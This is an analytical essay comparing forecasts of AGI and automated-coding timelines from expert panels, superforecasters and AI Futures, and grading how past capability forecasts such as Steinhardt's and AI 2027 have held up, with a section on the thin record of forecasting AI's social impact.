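The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a system on sale to customers that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

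The median years, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that the event happens before 2100. Under the same assumption, experts gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens before 2100 gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the panel does not expect AGI by 2050.

Asking what a panel will agree on is also unusual. A panellist might expect AGI in 2045 but think that most colleagues will be slow to admit it. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that launched the panel, discusses an error in how the institute framed another question of this kind. The institute has since corrected the error.

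AI Futures forecasts the arrival of something narrower, an "Automated Coder", which is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the group's forecasts as of August, assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model gave higher figures, 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

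The group's preferred method uses "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If uplift is now only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo finds plausible, reaching 20 takes about 44 months, which gives a date of 2030. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the figure for current uplift, which companies mostly estimate by asking their own staff.

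An Automated Coder could arrive in 2029 and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in 2050 without either group being wrong, since an AI that programs very well may still negotiate poorly. But the two groups also seem to disagree about how quickly automated coding leads to everything else. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after the full automation of coding, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it after about two. Superintelligence in the early 2030s would presumably meet the institute's definition of AGI if it were cheap enough to sell, yet the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

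Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four trajectories. They think the evidence can't rule out any of them, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, these scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments. Their contribution was a range of possibilities, from a plateau near the 2025 level to AI that broadly surpasses people by 2030. Such a range is a reason for a ministry not to rely on one future, but it doesn't help the ministry choose between two plans that do well in different parts of the range.

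A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI companies had warned about.

### How forecasts of capability have done

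Steinhardt made his 2023 forecasts by extrapolation. He thought AI surprises people because they look at what it can do now and add whatever improvement feels reasonable, when they should measure how fast it has been improving and project that forward. His forecasts were for 2030, so any assessment of them in 2026 is provisional.

Several of these forecasts look too cautious. Steinhardt cited the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the median forecast for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was 2028. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. He also expected AI to be superhuman at programming by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a programming contest for university teams. Contest problems are far neater than most programming, so this result doesn't fully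 confirm the forecast, but it came well before 2030.

Steinhardt's forecast about machine-learning research has held up particularly well. He expected AI in 2030 to run experiments and write up the results by itself, while researchers chose the direction and judged the work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 were good at engineering but poor at research, which is close to the division of labour he expected four years later.

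He also guessed that AI would be able to do work that takes a person several days before somebody had to correct it. Claude Mythos Preview could do about half the software tasks that take a person two working days, but it was reliable only on much shorter ones. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale model of a Ferrari by itself, and it is too early to judge that forecast. He gave no probabilities for most of his capability forecasts, so nobody can score them exactly.

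Many other forecasters underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which have known answers. On four tests of AI, including the mathematics contest, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

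Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple program that continued the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts showed no sign of beating it. This gives some support to Steinhardt's method, but many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, where continuing a trend is bound to work well.

The 2025 panel made a similar mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the leap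 looks smaller when compared with their combined total.

People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was that AI would score 40% on a set of hard mathematics problems by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress in repairing software (88% forecast, 81% for the best model) and underestimated it in computer security (62% forecast, 82% result).

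AI 2027 was even more optimistic. The AI Futures Project grades the scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace. If something that takes 12 months in the scenario really takes 16, the pace is 75%. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the advance would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

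The grading of the scenario is a self-assessment, and the result depends on how the measures are combined. It first averages within categories such as computing power and revenue. Counting each prediction separately raises the average to 75%, partly because nearly half of the predictions are about computing power. By August 2026, the self-assessment put the pace at 70% to 90%.

AI 2027's good grade so far is weak evidence for its most important part, a warning that depends on what happens after AI automates coding. Its predictions for 2025 mostly continued obvious trends, and accuracy on those may not carry over to the warning. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on short-term questions had no distinctive view of humanity's long-term risks.

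### The thin record on social impact

Hardly anyone has a comparable record of forecasting AI's effects on society. The survey that Epoch AI analysed included two questions close to this subject, and the forecasters got them wrong in opposite directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. So it isn't enough to assume that everything will happen sooner than forecasters think. AI Futures also calls its prediction of public concern its biggest error, though it suspects that the survey it used was a poor measure.

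Even revenue only partly measures social impact. It shows that people paid for AI, but not whether the work was useful or who lost a job. The survey's questions about danger were no better, because they asked forecasters to predict how OpenAI would rate the risks of its own models. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risks, so the question could not be answered.

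Other records mix predictions about technology, business and politics. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. One partly correct forecast, about society, was that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue in the United States and affect the 2026 elections. The first part happened, but the report did not count the second as fulfilled. *Situational Awareness, a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track and one clearly wrong. The wrong one, that open-source models would fade, was about who would have the technology rather than how good it would be.

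Forecasts of wider effects exist, but most are too recent to grade. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be about as important as electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. The last two add up to 35%, well above the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of human-level ability, or without ever meeting it.

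Panellists made a more concrete forecast about hiring. People with no more than a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. The institute can check this forecast, but even if it is correct, that would not show that AI was responsible for the low share, since some panellists gave AI as the reason and others gave the state of the economy.

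More useful forecasts would link capability to its effects. The institute could ask what share of new hires will be beginners in 2030 if the best AI succeeds on 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and what share if it succeeds on only 50%. Somebody who believes in bottlenecks should give similar answers to both, while somebody who believes human-level ability is enough should expect far fewer beginners in the first case. Only one of the conditions could come true, so the other forecast would remain untested. AI Futures has the same difficulty, because if governments or companies slow development, nobody will be able to say whether its dates were right.

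Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted labour force participation (the share of people who have a job or are looking for one) in the OECD countries. That question resolves in 2030. The result will show whose forecast was closest, but a ministry will still have to work out how much of any change came from AI and how much from ageing populations, immigration or a recession.
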